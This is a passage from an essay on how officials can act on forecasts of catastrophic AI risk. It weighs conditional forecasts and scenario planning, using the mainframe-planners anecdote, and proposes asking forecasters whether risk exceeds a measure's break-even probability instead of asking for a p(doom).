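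Officials can use a conditional forecast, such as "5% if progress is rapid", to decide what to watch for, but it doesn't include the probability of the condition. The condition also doesn't necessarily cause the risk, as Alexander warned. Forecasters might give a higher risk in futures where governments halt AI development simply because a halt is most likely after a frightening accident. Officials need to ask what would happen if they imposed a halt under current conditions.

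Harford argues for scenarios, which describe possible futures and needn't include numbers. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners in the mainframe computer industry, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still failed them, because they hadn't thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford says the planners should have hired a science-fiction writer. Officials who hear that the risk is 5% have a similar problem, because they can't tell from that number whether to protect power grids, monitor biology laboratories or secure data centers.

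But scenarios don't show how likely each future is, and a vivid one can draw money away from a duller but more probable danger. The mainframe planners needed a scenario to make them think of laptops, but before closing a factory they would also have needed to estimate how many people would buy laptops.

Officials could use scenarios to find measures worth considering, then calculate the break-even probability for each. They could ask forecasters whether the risk without the measure is above that probability, and why, instead of asking for a p(doom). A forecaster who can't choose between 0.5% and 5% may still have good reasons to think the risk is above 0.1%, and the public could examine those reasons before the measure takes effect.
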